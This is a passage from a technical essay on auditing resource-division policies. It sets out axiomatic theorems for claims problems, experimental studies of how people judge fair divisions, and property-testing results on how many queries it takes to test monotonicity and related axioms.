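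When a theorem names a family of rules, the check must first identify the policy's parameter. Suppose a policy awards (19.4, 58.7, 121.9) in the running example. If it satisfies the four axioms of Schlegel's symmetric theorem, its θ must be 0.01, because no other value gives those awards. That value determines every other award the policy makes. From an estate of 400, it must award (53.4, 128.7, 217.9), which is each claim minus the award in the table for θ = −0.01. Any other answer proves that the policy violates at least one of the four axioms. The method needs at least three potential claimants. If a policy only ever serves the same two people, bilateral consistency requires nothing of it, and many more rules satisfy both compositions.

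The theorems also show which axioms an auditor should not require together. Adding self-duality to Schlegel's four axioms leaves only the proportional rule, because switching from awards to losses turns θ into −θ. Adding claims truncation invariance instead leaves only CEA. No rule satisfies all six axioms, so no amount of training will let a policy pass an audit that includes them all.

No division rule can satisfy *full additivity*, even without other axioms. It requires that when the claims and estates of two problems are added together, the awards add up too. With claims of (100, 0) on an estate of 100, the awards must be (100, 0). Adding a problem with claims of (0, 100) on an estate of 0 gives a combined problem with claims of (100, 100) on an estate of 100, and its awards must still be (100, 0). But adding claims of (0, 100) on an estate of 100 to claims of (100, 0) on an estate of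 0 gives the same combined problem, and this time the awards must be (0, 100).

Axioms that are compatible when dividing money may conflict when the goods come in whole units. Schlegel cites Moulin's result that, for indivisible units and without lotteries, only priority rules satisfy consistency and the two composition axioms, and priority rules do not treat equals equally. An auditor of a policy that assigns hospital beds without lotteries therefore cannot require those three axioms together with equal treatment of equals.

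All of these theorems assume that the axioms hold exactly and on every problem. They do not imply that a policy is close to the named rule if it satisfies the axioms on only 99 per cent of problems, or only to within 1 per cent of the estate. They also assume that the rule is defined for every problem of the relevant kind. Schlegel's theorem covers claims of any size, so it does not directly apply to a network that accepts claims only up to 1,000.

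## What people judge to be a fair division

The theorems show which axioms can hold together, but not which ones a policy ought to satisfy. One way to choose is to find out what people think is fair. Thomson describes four ways to do this, which are to have people choose among possible awards for a claims problem, negotiate over money, compare rules, or compare properties of rules. The last would be the most useful for an audit, but in 2014 Thomson knew of no study that had tried it. The evidence about axioms therefore has to come from people's choices of awards and rules.

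### Choosing awards on paper

Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009), in *Equality preference in the claims problem*, gave nine claims problems to 548 economics and business students in Belgium and Germany. For each problem, the students picked the most just awards from a list, with no money at stake. About half read about a firm whose three owners had agreed on different salaries because they contributed to different degrees, and whose revenue one month was too low to cover those salaries. The others read about a government that could no longer pay three pensioners in full, where the pensioners' entitlements reflected their past contributions.

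Three of the nine problems are the running example in euros, with claims of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The table shows all amounts divided by ten and the percentage of students who chose each division.

| Estate | Awards | Rules that give them | Firm (%) | Pensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | (100, 175, 175) | CEA | 2 | 0 |
| 450 | (100, 150, 200) | None of the five | 12 | 17 |
| 450 | (75, 150, 225) | Proportional | 65 | 64 |
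| 450 | (66.7, 141.7, 241.7) | Random arrival | 4 | 6 |
| 450 | (50, 150, 250) | CEL, Talmud | 16 | 13 |
| 300 | (100, 100, 100) | CEA | 1 | 3 |
| 300 | (70, 100, 130) | None of the five | 12 | 21 |
| 300 | (50, 100, 150) | Proportional, Talmud, random arrival | 73 | 66 |
| 300 | (33.3, 83.3, 183.3) | None of the five | 8 | 7 |
| 300 | (0, 100, 200) | CEL | 4 | 2 |
| 150 | (50, 50, 50) | CEA, Talmud | 8 | 17 |
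| 150 | (33.3, 58.3, 58.3) | Random arrival | 3 | 12 |
| 150 | (25, 50, 75) | Proportional | 70 | 55 |
| 150 | (15, 50, 85) | None of the five | 13 | 9 |
| 150 | (0, 25, 125) | CEL | 4 | 2 |

The proportional awards were the most popular in all nine problems. But with an estate of 300, three of the five rules give the same awards, so the 73 per cent who chose them could include followers of each. Only a person's answers to several problems can show which rule they follow. In the firm version, 36 per cent of students chose the proportional awards in all nine problems, and 2 per cent followed CEL throughout. In the pensions version, the figures were 19 and 1 per cent. Nobody in either version followed CEA, the Talmud rule or random arrival throughout.

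Most students therefore followed none of the rules exactly. Bosmans and Schokkaert also matched each student to the nearest of eight rules, the one that differed from the student's answers by the fewest euros in total. The proportional rule was nearest for 71 per cent of students in the firm version and 56 per cent in the pensions version. Its support in the pensions version is thus 19 per cent if only exact followers count, and 56 per cent if students are matched to the nearest rule.

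### Which estates separate the rules

How much we can learn from an answer depends on the size of the estate. For the running example, the next table shows how much would have to move between claimants to get from the proportional awards to those of each other rule.

| Estate | CEA | CEL | Talmud | Random arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 33.3 | 50 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
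| 400 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 16.7 |
| 570 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An estate of 300 is best for separating the proportional rule from CEA and CEL, because both differences reach their maximum of 50 there. It cannot separate the proportional rule from the Talmud or random arrival rules, but estates of 200 and 400 separate all five. When the estate is almost large enough to pay everyone in full, the rules nearly agree. At 570, for example, the proportional and CEL awards differ by less than 1 per cent of the estate.

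Differences that small can disappear when people round their answers. Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, asked 59 students in Vienna how a neutral arbitrator should divide 2,050 between two people whose claims summed to 2,490. The students tended to answer in multiples of 50. When the claims were 1,640 and 850, the proportional rule gave the larger claimant 1,350 and CEL gave 1,420, which rounds to 1,400, one step of 50 above the proportional award.

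Averaging the answers can also mislead. When the claims were 1,980 and 510, the students on average gave the larger claimant 75.4 per cent of the estate. CEA gives 75.1 per cent and the proportional rule 79.5, so CEA seems to fit best. But 14 of the 29 students were closest to the proportional rule and only seven to CEA. Four who were closest to an equal split helped pull the average down. A network trained on these answers to minimise squared error would therefore come close to a rule that few of the students had used.

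### From awards to axioms

Someone who picks the proportional awards need not care about consistency or the composition axioms. The proportional rule satisfies most of the axioms in this literature, so the choice could reflect any of them. People may also choose its awards because they are easy to calculate, which Bosmans and Schokkaert suspect is why the rule did especially well with claims of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.

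Inferring which axioms people reject is safer, because some awards are incompatible with an axiom. With an estate of 300 in the running example, the shortfall is also 300, so self-duality requires each claimant to get exactly half their claim. Those awards were chosen by 73 per cent of students in the firm version and 66 per cent in the pensions version. The other students chose awards that no self-dual rule can give.

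When the estate is 150, claims truncation invariance means that cutting the claims of 200 and 300 to 150 must not change the awards. The two claims are then equal, so equal treatment of equals requires the same award for both. But 87 per cent of students in the firm version and 66 per cent in the pensions version gave more to the person who claimed 300, which no rule that satisfies both axioms would do. It seems unlikely that so many students object to treating equals equally, so most of them probably think that a claim should count in full even when it exceeds the estate. The true share who think so may be higher than these figures, because students who wanted awards more equal than the proportional ones could only choose options that gave these two claimants the same amount.

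Both axioms are on the list that only the Talmud rule satisfies in full, which may help explain why nobody followed that rule. Still, the same students might have agreed with claims truncation invariance if someone had stated it to them in words, since it sounds reasonable that nobody can lose more than the amount being divided.

The answers also suggest two axioms that people do hold. The first is that a larger claim should get a strictly larger award. With an estate of 300, students who wanted more equality than the proportional rule offers mostly chose (70, 100, 130), and very few chose (100, 100, 100). The second is that everyone with a claim should get something. In another problem, with claims equivalent to 150, 200 and 250, CEL gives the smallest claimant 50 from an estate of 300 but nothing from an estate of 150. Support for CEL's awards was lower with the smaller estate, falling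 from 22 to 5 per cent in the firm version and from 15 to 3 per cent in the pensions version. Some students stated both concerns in their written comments. Adding these two axioms to the four in Schlegel's symmetric theorem would exclude CEA and CEL but leave every rule between them.

As the estate shrank, between 10 and 34 per cent of students moved towards more equal awards, depending on the claims, the version and the country. In Schlegel's family of rules, the parameter θ fixes whether a rule favours larger or smaller claimants relative to proportional division, whatever the estate. Anyone who favours the larger claimants at an estate of 450 and the smaller ones at 150 must therefore be violating one of the four axioms behind that family, or not following a rule at all.

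Students who were always at least as egalitarian as the proportional rule could still be consistent. One rule that fits this pattern, proposed by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, first pays everyone a fixed sum and then divides the rest in proportion to the remaining claims. With a first payment of 25 in the running example, the smallest claimant gets 17.5 per cent of an estate of 450 but 23.8 per cent of an estate of 150. Under the proportional rule, the share is 16.7 per cent for both.

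These nine problems do not test several central axioms. No problem has two equal claims, so equal treatment of equals cannot be tested. Every problem has three claimants, so the results give no evidence about consistency. The claims always add up to 6,000 euros, so no problem is a scaled-up or scaled-down version of another, as a test of homogeneity would require.

### Decisions with money at stake

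Students can answer a questionnaire carelessly without harming anyone. In *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*, Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015) gave the answers real consequences. The 109 participants, all students at a Norwegian business school, worked for up to 31 short rounds in any of five "firms", doing tasks such as adding numbers. Each time they met a production target, they earned a claim of 15 Norwegian kroner on that firm. For each participant, three of the firms then went bankrupt, with enough left to cover 35, 50 or 65 per cent of the claims.

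The participants then acted as arbitrators. Most made four decisions, each dividing what was left of a firm between two other people. They had no stake in these cases, but their decisions determined how much the claimants were paid. From 426 decisions, Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 85.4 per cent of participants endorsed the proportional rule. Some followed CEL, and almost nobody followed CEA. An initial analysis found no sign of the Talmud rule. That rule gives the same awards as the proportional rule when half the money is left, so only the other cases could have revealed it.

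The 85.4 per cent is an estimate from a random utility model, which treats each decision as a view of fairness plus random error and estimates how common each view is. It doesn't count people who always chose proportional awards, so it is more comparable to Bosmans and Schokkaert's nearest-rule figures than to their much lower figures for exact agreement.

People who divide money between themselves behave differently. In the second part of their study, Gächter and Riedl had 40 pairs of students compete in a general-knowledge quiz, and the student who did better in each pair got the larger claim. A roll of two dice gave each pair a one-in-twelve chance of having their claims paid in full. Otherwise they had 15 minutes to agree on a division of 2,050 points, and got nothing from the bargaining if they failed. In the third part, other students read descriptions of four rules and ranked them.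 The table gives the percentage of answers or agreements closest to each rule. For the third part, it gives the percentage of students who ranked each rule first.

| Task | Claims | Responses | Proportional | CEA | CEL | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting fair awards | 1,640 and 850 | 30 | 60 | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| Setting fair awards | 1,980 and 510 | 29 | 48 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Ranking described rules | 1,640 and 850 | 31 | 87 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
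| Ranking described rules | 1,980 and 510 | 29 | 66 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Negotiating | 1,640 and 850 | 9 | 22 | 44 | 0 | 33 |
| Negotiating | 1,980 and 510 | 22 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 68 |

When the claims were 1,640 and 850, the outsiders gave the larger claimant 65.2 per cent on average, and the negotiators agreed on an average of 57.3 per cent. When the claims were 1,980 and 510, the outsiders' average rose to 75.4 per cent, but the negotiators' average rose only to 58.5 per cent. The claims still had some influence on the negotiators, because every agreement in a control experiment without claims was an equal split.

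Gächter and Riedl conclude that CEA best predicts the agreements, based on ranking the rules by how close each came to the agreements and averaging the ranks. When the claims were 1,980 and 510, however, an equal split was the closest for 15 of the 22 pairs that agreed, and nine of these pairs split the money exactly in half. Those nine agreements gave 1,025 points to someone who had claimed only 510, whereas a division rule cannot give anyone more than they claimed.

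One explanation for the gap is that both negotiators get nothing if they fail to agree, so the larger claimant has no stronger position than the other. Gächter and Riedl add that people tend to confuse what is fair with what benefits them. In an earlier bargaining study, they found that entitlements, which they describe as a "moral property right", affected opening offers, concessions and how long the bargaining lasted.

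The procedure can also determine the result. In *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims* (Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, 2009), 300 students played games in which each player names a rule. Suppose two people claim 100 and 300 from an estate of 200, and the smaller claimant names CEA while the larger names CEL. In the first game, each claim is replaced by the larger of the two awards its holder would get under the named rules. CEA gives (100, 100) and CEL gives (0, 200), so the claims become 100 and 200. In the next round, CEL gives (50, 150), so the larger claim falls to 150. Over further rounds, the claims approach (100, 100), the CEA division.

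In another game, players who disagree each collect the smaller of the two awards, and the named rules divide what remains. The larger claimant here collects 100, then 50, then 25, and ends up with the whole estate, as under CEL. A third game similarly leads to the proportional awards. The students quickly settled on whichever rule the game favoured, so their play reflects the games' design more than their views of fairness.

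Herrero and colleagues therefore added a majority game, in which players each name a rule and earn what it awards them only if a majority names the same one. The proportional rule won overwhelmingly, especially when the researchers presented the game as a bankruptcy. Players in this game do best by naming the rule they expect others to name, so the result shows that people see the proportional rule as the obvious point of agreement, not necessarily as the fairest rule. But when Herrero and colleagues asked another 164 students to act as arbitrators, 90 per cent of them also chose the proportional rule more often than any other.

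A policy that allocates other people's money is like an arbitrator, so outsiders' judgments are the better guide to what it should do. The bargaining results are more relevant to whether claimants would accept its decisions.

### The story behind the claims

If people divide the same amounts differently depending on where the claims come from, no single division rule can match their judgments. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested for such differences by giving the same mathematical problem different stories. Their problems involve no prior claims, so the results cannot show which division rule people prefer. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who had five minutes at the end of their entrance examination to answer one such question by choosing from a list.

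In each story, Jones and Smith share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. In the first, they want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. If Jones takes eight grapefruit and Smith takes everything else, each gets 800 milligrams. In other stories, given to different respondents, the numbers are the prices in cents that Jones and Smith would pay for a pound of each fruit, or the amount of the vitamin each of them believes it contains. Some versions lowered Smith's figure. The table gives the percentages for three of the five options.

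| What the numbers describe | Smith's figure | Respondents | Equal benefit to both | All grapefruit to Jones, all avocados to Smith | Half of each fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 163 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Needs | 20 | 146 | 82 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs | 9.1 | 52 | 38 | 12 | 17 |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28 | 35 | 9 |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6 | 47 | 12 |
| Beliefs | 50 | 145 | 51 | 7 | 34 |

Most respondents gave Smith more fruit when his body made poorer use of it, but few did when he merely liked it less. There was a limit even for needs. When Smith's body absorbed only 9.1 milligrams of nutrient from each fruit, equal benefit would have left Jones with only two grapefruit, and most respondents rejected that division.

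Another question described an inheritance of $1,000, which one brother believed to be worth $1,200 and the other $800. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent split it equally. The rest gave $600 to the first brother and $400 to the second, so that each would think he had received half.

Studies of claims problems also find that people's judgments depend on the context of the claims. Bosmans and Schokkaert describe an earlier questionnaire in which claims differed sometimes because of hours worked and sometimes because of talent, and respondents favoured different divisions in each case. The questionnaire comes from *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice* (Schokkaert and Overlaet, 1989), which concludes that people see differences in effort as the main justification for unequal shares. Herrero and colleagues cite a health care study by Cuadras-Morató and colleagues in which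 people judging impartially slightly preferred constrained equal losses (CEL).

In the study by Bosmans and Schokkaert, whether the story concerned a firm or pensions made almost no difference to the answers on some problems and a large difference on others. When the claims were 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros and the estate was 4,500, about 65 per cent chose the proportional awards in both versions. When the claims were 500, 2,000 and 3,500 and the estate was 3,000, 70 per cent chose the proportional awards for the firm but only 44 per cent did for the pensions, where 40 per cent wanted something more equal. The smallest proportional award is 750 euros in the first problem and 250 in the second. Bosmans and Schokkaert note that the guaranteed minimum income in both countries was close to 500 euros, and suggest that students wanted the pensioners to have enough to live on. If so, the students'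 judgments depend on the actual sums of money and violate homogeneity.

The two versions differ in several ways, so the study cannshow which difference mattered. The firm's owners have other income and face a shortfall in one month, while the pensioners may depend on their pensions and face a lasting cut. A policy with no information about people's other income could not respond to need as these students did. If an auditor holds such information fixed, a policy can treat pensions and salaries differently and still satisfy every axiom within each setting.

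Less is known about differences between populations. The Belgian and German students gave very similar answers, with no significant difference in either version. Yaari and Bar-Hillel obtained almost the same answers to their first question from economists in Israel and the United States. But almost all participants in these studies were students, prospective students or economists. Belgium and Germany also both link pensions to contributions, which may have made proportional cuts seem natural. These studies don't show how pensioners, creditors or people in countries with a different kind of pension system would answer.

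### Should popular judgment choose the axioms?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that theories of justice need testing against evidence, in the form of people's moral judgments. In their procedure, a theorist proposes axioms, finds the methods of division that satisfy them, and checks what those methods recommend. If the recommendations conflict too sharply with people's judgments, the theorist revises the axioms and starts again. The aim is what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a point at which further changes would do more harm than good. Schokkaert and Overlaet likewise argue that formal theories of justice cannot neglect the moral intuitions people hold. Gächter and Riedl give a more practical reason to consider people's judgments, that a rule has to be acceptable to those who will live under it.

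On this view, an auditor of a policy that cuts salaries should drop the axiom of claims truncation invariance. If the auditor tested for it together with equal treatment of equals, a policy that awarded (25, 50, 75) from an estate of 150 in the running example would fail, even though 70 per cent of students in the firm version considered that division the most just.

The main objection is that a norm can be popular without being justified. If most respondents gave less to members of a disliked minority who had the same claims as everyone else, that would not justify dropping equal treatment of equals. The axiom matters most to people whom a majority would treat badly. Yaari and Bar-Hillel accept part of this objection. They want to count only the considered judgments of disinterested people, and they write that at some point "we must be prepared to reject the judgments for the theory". They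 thought the study of justice was still far from that point.

Majorities can also support axioms that conflict. Self-duality, claims truncation invariance and Schlegel's four axioms can each sound reasonable, but no rule satisfies all six. If a poll asked about them separately and each won a majority, no policy could pass an audit against all six, and the poll would not show which axiom to give up.

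Some requirements can be justified without relying on what people find fair. Cappelen and colleagues note that the proportional rule gives claimants no reason to merge or split their claims. Suppose two creditors claim 100 and 300 from an estate of 200. CEA gives them 100 each, but if the larger creditor divides the claim among three companies, each claiming 100, the companies collect 150 in total. The proportional rule gives the larger creditor 150 either way. Where people can easily split their claims, this is a good reason to prefer the proportional rule, even if everyone thinks CEA is fairer.

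Popular judgment therefore seems more useful for challenging a list of axioms than for writing one. An auditor who fails a policy for making awards that most impartial people chose should be able to explain why. One possible reason to require claims truncation invariance is that claimants report their own claims, and the axiom removes any gain from claiming more than the whole estate. That reason is much weaker when the claims are salaries that everyone agreed on in advance.

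A more direct study could ask people both to divide several estates and to say whether they accept an axiom, then show them where their divisions violate it. Some would probably change their awards, and others would give up the axiom. An auditor could learn more from those revisions than from the first answers, because people would make them knowing what the axiom requires.

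## How many queries it takes to test an axiom

The simplest way to test an axiom is to draw problems at random from a stated distribution, check the axiom on each one and count the failures. If the axiom fails on a share p of problems, k independent checks all pass with probability (1 − p)^k. This probability drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/k, so an auditor who sees no failures in k checks can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/k. For example, 400 checks without a failure give a bound of about 0.75 per cent, and a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 checks.

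The number of checks needed does not depend on the number of claimants or the size of the network, but the number of evaluations per check depends on the axiom. For resource monotonicity, 400 checks take 800 evaluations. Testing bilateral consistency on 400 problems with ten claimants each takes 18,400 evaluations if every pair is tested. If some checks fail, the auditor will want to estimate the violation rate instead of bounding it. Estimating a rate of around 5 per cent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 checks.

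To test equal treatment of equals, the auditor has to create ties, because random problems rarely contain them even when claims are whole numbers. With claims from 1 to 1,000, only 0.3 per cent of random problems with three claimants contain a tie, so a sample of 400 includes about one. The auditor can draw a problem and copy one claimant's claim to another, but the resulting bound then applies only to problems constructed this way.

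If the policy is continuous, testing order preservation can also reveal unequal treatment of equal claimants. Suppose the policy gives the first-listed of two equal claimants 20 more than the second. If the second claim rises slightly, the first claimant still receives more despite now having the smaller claim, which violates order preservation. As long as no award moves by more than 1 when a claim moves by 1, the violation persists until the second claim is 10 larger. With claims drawn uniformly from 0 to 1,000, about 1 per cent of pairs fall in that range, so 400 random problems would probably reveal the bias.

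### Distance from an axiom

Property testing, a branch of computer science, measures how much of a policy would have to change for the axiom to hold everywhere, which a violation rate does not show. The *distance* from a function to a property is the smallest share of inputs on which the output would have to change for the function to have the property. A function is *ε-far* from the property if this distance is at least ε. Here ε is a share of inputs, not an imitation error.

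A tester must accept a function that has the property and reject one that is ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for functions that lack the property but are not ε-far from it. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer can make errors arbitrarily rare. A tester with *one-sided error* never rejects a function that has the property, so a rejection proves a violation. A tester with *two-sided error* can wrongly accept or wrongly reject. A tester is *adaptive* if it can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Consistency and composition checks are adaptive by nature.

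The violation rate can be far below the distance. With claims of 100, 200 and 300, consider again the rule that switches from CEA to CEL above an estate of 200. If the estate rises from 0 to 600 in steps of 1, awards fall at only one step, from 200 to 201. But making the rule resource monotonic would mean changing the awards for a third of all estates, for example by using CEL up to 200 as well. An auditor who only raised the estate by small amounts would probably miss the problem. Comparing two estates chosen at random is much more effective, and reveals a violation about 22 per cent of the time.

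### The edge tester on a small cube

The best-studied case is a policy that answers yes or no. Suppose it decides whether to give someone an indivisible unit based on n facts about them, each of which strengthens their claim. The policy is monotone if an additional fact never turns a yes into a no. With three facts, the eight possible cases correspond to the corners of a cube, and each of the cube's 12 edges connects two cases that differ in one fact. The *edge tester* picks edges at random and rejects the policy if it finds one where the extra fact turns a yes into a no.

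| Policy | Edges that violate monotonicity | Cases to change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if exactly two facts hold | 3 of 12 | 1 of 8 | 1/8 |
| Yes unless the first fact holds | 4 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 1/2 |

The first policy returns yes for everyone with two facts but no for the person with all three, so three edges violate monotonicity, and changing that one answer repairs them all. Under the second policy, all four edges that add the first fact violate monotonicity. These edges share no corners, so a repair has to change at least four answers. The second policy is four times as far from monotone as the first, but the edge tester is almost as likely to detect a violation in the first as in the second.

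For a policy at distance ε, the share of violating edges is between ε/n and 2ε. It is at most 2ε because a repair must change at least one end of every violating edge, and each case lies on only n edges. It is at least ε/n because the policy has at least ε·2^(n−1) violating edges out of n·2^(n−1), by a counting argument that *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2024) uses to explain the edge tester.

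The proof sorts the policy one fact at a time, swapping the two answers on every edge that adds that fact and violates monotonicity. Sorting by one fact never increases the number of violating edges for the others, so the policy is monotone after n rounds. Each swap changes two answers, so the number of changed answers is at most twice the original number of violating edges. Since any repair changes at least ε·2^n answers, the original policy had at least ε·2^(n−1) violating edges.

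The edge tester therefore needs on the order of n/ε checks. With 30 facts there are over a billion cases, but checking 264 random edges is enough to detect any policy at distance 1/8 with probability 2/3. For three facts, it is easier to check all 12 edges.

### Yes/no policies with many inputs

Khot, Minzer and Safra found a faster tester that needs about √n/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors. It compares cases that differ in 1, 2, 4, 8 or more facts, instead of always adding one fact. If a policy wrongly penalises one particular fact, adding many facts at once is more likely to include it.

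Such a jump is useful only up to a certain length. Most cases have within about √n of n/2 facts. Suppose a policy approves every case above this range, rejects every case below it, and approves a case within it unless one secret fact holds. Two cases can reveal the violation only if both lie in the range, so they differ in at most about 2√n facts. The chance that these include the secret fact is at most about 2/√n, which suggests that a test needs on the order of √n comparisons.

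Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* that an adaptive tester, which can learn from earlier answers, cannot do much better. They use random conditions to divide the cases into a vast number of small regions. In the monotone version of their construction, the answer is constant within each region. In the other version, the answer in each region either follows or reverses a single secret fact, the same one in every region. To tell the versions apart, a tester has to change the secret fact without leaving a region, and changing many more than √n facts at once almost always leads out of it. In earlier constructions, an adaptive tester could succeed with about n^(1/3) queries by reusing what it had learned in one region to explore others.

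For any c > 0, there is a distance from monotonicity at which every tester needs on the order of n^(0.5−c) queries. This distance shrinks as c does, which left open whether a faster tester might exist for policies at a fixed distance. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (Minzer, 2025) closed this gap with a method that turns any policy at a small distance from monotone into a larger policy at a fixed distance, while keeping monotone policies monotone. Adaptive queries therefore give almost no advantage. For a policy with 10,000 inputs, √n is 100, so a large number of inputs does not by itself prevent testing.

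Learned policies are also rarely exactly monotone, so a tester may reject one because of a few harmless errors. A *tolerant* tester must accept policies that are close to monotone and reject those that are far from it. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) proves that if these two distances differ by a fixed amount, any non-adaptive tolerant tester needs a number of queries exponential in n^(1/4). *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions* (2019) gives a tester that rejects policies at least ε from monotone, but it is only guaranteed to accept those within about ε/√n. An auditor needs far fewer queries to estimate a violation rate than to estimate a distance.

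These results also measure distance as if every combination of facts were equally likely, which is rarely true of real applicants. If the auditor can sample from the real distribution but knows nothing else about it, testing monotonicity takes a number of queries exponential in n. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) considers a tester that may abstain when it detects that the distribution is not uniform, but non-adaptive testing still takes a number of queries exponential in n^(1/4). The 3/k bound from random sampling holds for any distribution the auditor can sample from, but it bounds only the violation rate.

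Distance is also misleading when the good is scarce. If a policy gives a transplant to one applicant in 1,000, changing all its answers to no makes it monotone, so its distance is at most 0.001 however badly it chooses the recipients. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* proposes dividing the number of changes by the number of yes answers instead. This seems the better measure for scarce goods, since it counts mistakes as a share of the goods handed out. The tester then needs a way to draw random recipients, which an auditor with access to past decisions may have. If there are N yes answers, about (log N)/ε queries are enough.

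Sometimes the only information available is a list of cases and which of them have stronger claims than others, as when applicants are comparable only if one is worse off on every criterion. In *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs*, Yoshida (2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for non-adaptive testers in this setting. In the worst case, testing N cases at distance ε takes about √(N/ε) queries, or around 1,000 for 10,000 cases and a distance of 1 per cent. Fewer are needed if the list contains few comparable pairs.

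### Testing awards

*On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) studies auctions in which a player's allocation should not fall when that player raises their bid. This is claims monotonicity with bids in place of claims and allocations in place of awards. The tester picks a player at random, fixes everyone else's bid, and compares the player's allocations at two bids. With n players and m possible bids, it needs on the order of (n log m)/ε queries.

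They also prove that the factor of n is unavoidable. Only a comparison that changes a single player's bid can prove a violation, because a player's allocation may legitimately fall when others raise their bids. For a yes/no policy, by contrast, it can help to change many inputs at once. With yes/no bids, any set of q queries contains single-bid comparisons for at most q − 1 different players. A non-adaptive tester with one-sided error therefore needs at least about 2n/3 queries to have a good chance of detecting a mechanism that violates the axiom for just one unknown player. A more general proof covers adaptive testers and two-sided error.

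Any violation the tester finds in a division rule is genuine, but the tester's guarantee does not fully apply to division rules, because these auctions have no fixed estate. The tester could accept a policy that is far from every division rule satisfying claims monotonicity if the policy is close to a function that satisfies the axiom but whose awards do not sum to the estate.

Resource monotonicity takes fewer queries to test, because only the estate varies and one comparison checks every claimant's award. For a function of one variable with m possible values, testers need on the order of log m queries for a fixed distance from monotonicity, as Ferreira Pinto (2023) notes in *Directed Poincaré Inequalities and L¹ Monotonicity Testing of Lipschitz Functions*. They compare values at many different spacings to catch both brief dips and single large drops. An auditor can apply this method to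 randomly drawn claims, using about (log m)/ε queries regardless of the number of claimants. The requirement that awards sum to the estate causes no difficulty, because one can interpolate linearly between acceptable awards at two estates, and the awards in between still have the right sum and never fall as the estate grows.

### Smooth functions

Counting changed outputs makes little sense for a network that outputs amounts, because an error of a penny counts as much as the loss of a whole award. Ferreira Pinto instead measures distance by the average amount the outputs would have to change. The 2023 tester picks a random input vector and a random coordinate, and rejects if the output's slope in that coordinate is negative. It needs on the order of nL/ε queries, where n is the number of inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and L is the steepest possible slope. A function at distance ε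 must have downward slopes that add up to order ε on average. Since no slope is steeper than L, they cannot all be confined to a tiny set of inputs.

A year later, Ferreira Pinto (2024), in *Directed Isoperimetry and Monotonicity Testing*, reduced the dependence on the number of inputs to its square root. The new tester raises a random selection of inputs together and rejects if the output falls. The share of inputs it selects varies from one query to the next. It needs on the order of

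√d · M²/ε²

queries, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of inputs, again scaled to run from 0 to 1. M limits how fast the output can change, so that moving the inputs by a distance t changes the output by at most M·t. The distance ε is the root-mean-square amount by which the outputs would have to change to make the function monotone. Halving ε or doubling M quadruples the number of queries, while quadrupling the number of inputs only doubles it.

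This tester requires the output to rise with every input. A claimant's award should rise with the estate and the claimant's own claim, but it usually falls as other claims rise. Reversing the sign of the other claims would test a stronger property than claims monotonicity, which does not specify how each of the other awards must respond. To test resource monotonicity, the auditor can draw the claims at random and treat the estate as the only input, so d is 1. If no award changes faster than the estate, M is also 1. Ignoring a constant factor, the test then takes 400 queries when ε is 5 per cent of the largest estate and 10,000 when ε is 1 per cent.

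M is hard to know because a steep drop could lie between two tested problems. Ferreira Pinto's 2023 paper uses this idea to prove a lower bound on the number of queries, by placing a region where the function decreases inside a small ball that few queries are likely to hit. An auditor without access to slopes can estimate each one from two nearby evaluations, but the guarantee then requires the slope to change gradually. ReLU networks do not meet this condition because their slope jumps at kinks. With access to the weights, the auditor can compute the slope exactly at almost every input.

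### Sampling the weights

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) develops testers that an auditor with access to a network's weights could use to learn about the network by reading only a few of them. The basic model has n yes/no inputs, one layer of m hidden ReLU units and a single output. All weights lie between −1 and 1, there are no constant terms, and the network outputs yes if the final sum is positive.

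The first test checks whether a network always outputs no. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The tester samples some of the network's input units and hidden units, reads the weights that connect them, and checks whether this smaller network ever produces a sum clearly above zero. The number of weights it reads depends on the required accuracy but not on the size of the network. It can also detect networks that output yes so rarely that finding a yes by testing random inputs would take exponentially many attempts.

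The tester's distance measures how much of the network must be edited, whereas the earlier distances measure how many of its answers are wrong. A network is (ε, δ)-close to a property if changing at most a share ε of the weights in each layer can make it agree, on all but a share δ of inputs, with some function that has the property.

Czumaj and Sohler prove that a large enough network is always close to either the function that always outputs no or the OR function, which outputs yes unless every input value is zero. For a random input, the final sum rarely differs from its average by much more than √n·m, because changing one input value moves the sum by at most m. Editing a share ε of the weights can shift the average by about εnm/2, which exceeds √n·m when n is large. Such an edit can raise a positive average until almost every input gets a yes, or lower any other average until almost every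 input gets a no.

The theorem requires ε to be at least 1/m and at least 2√(ln(2/δ)/n). With δ at 1 per cent, the second limit is 46 per cent of the weights for 100 inputs and 4.6 per cent for 10,000. Both target functions are monotone and symmetric, meaning that the order of the inputs doesn't matter, so a tester for either property can accept every network without reading any weights when ε meets both limits.

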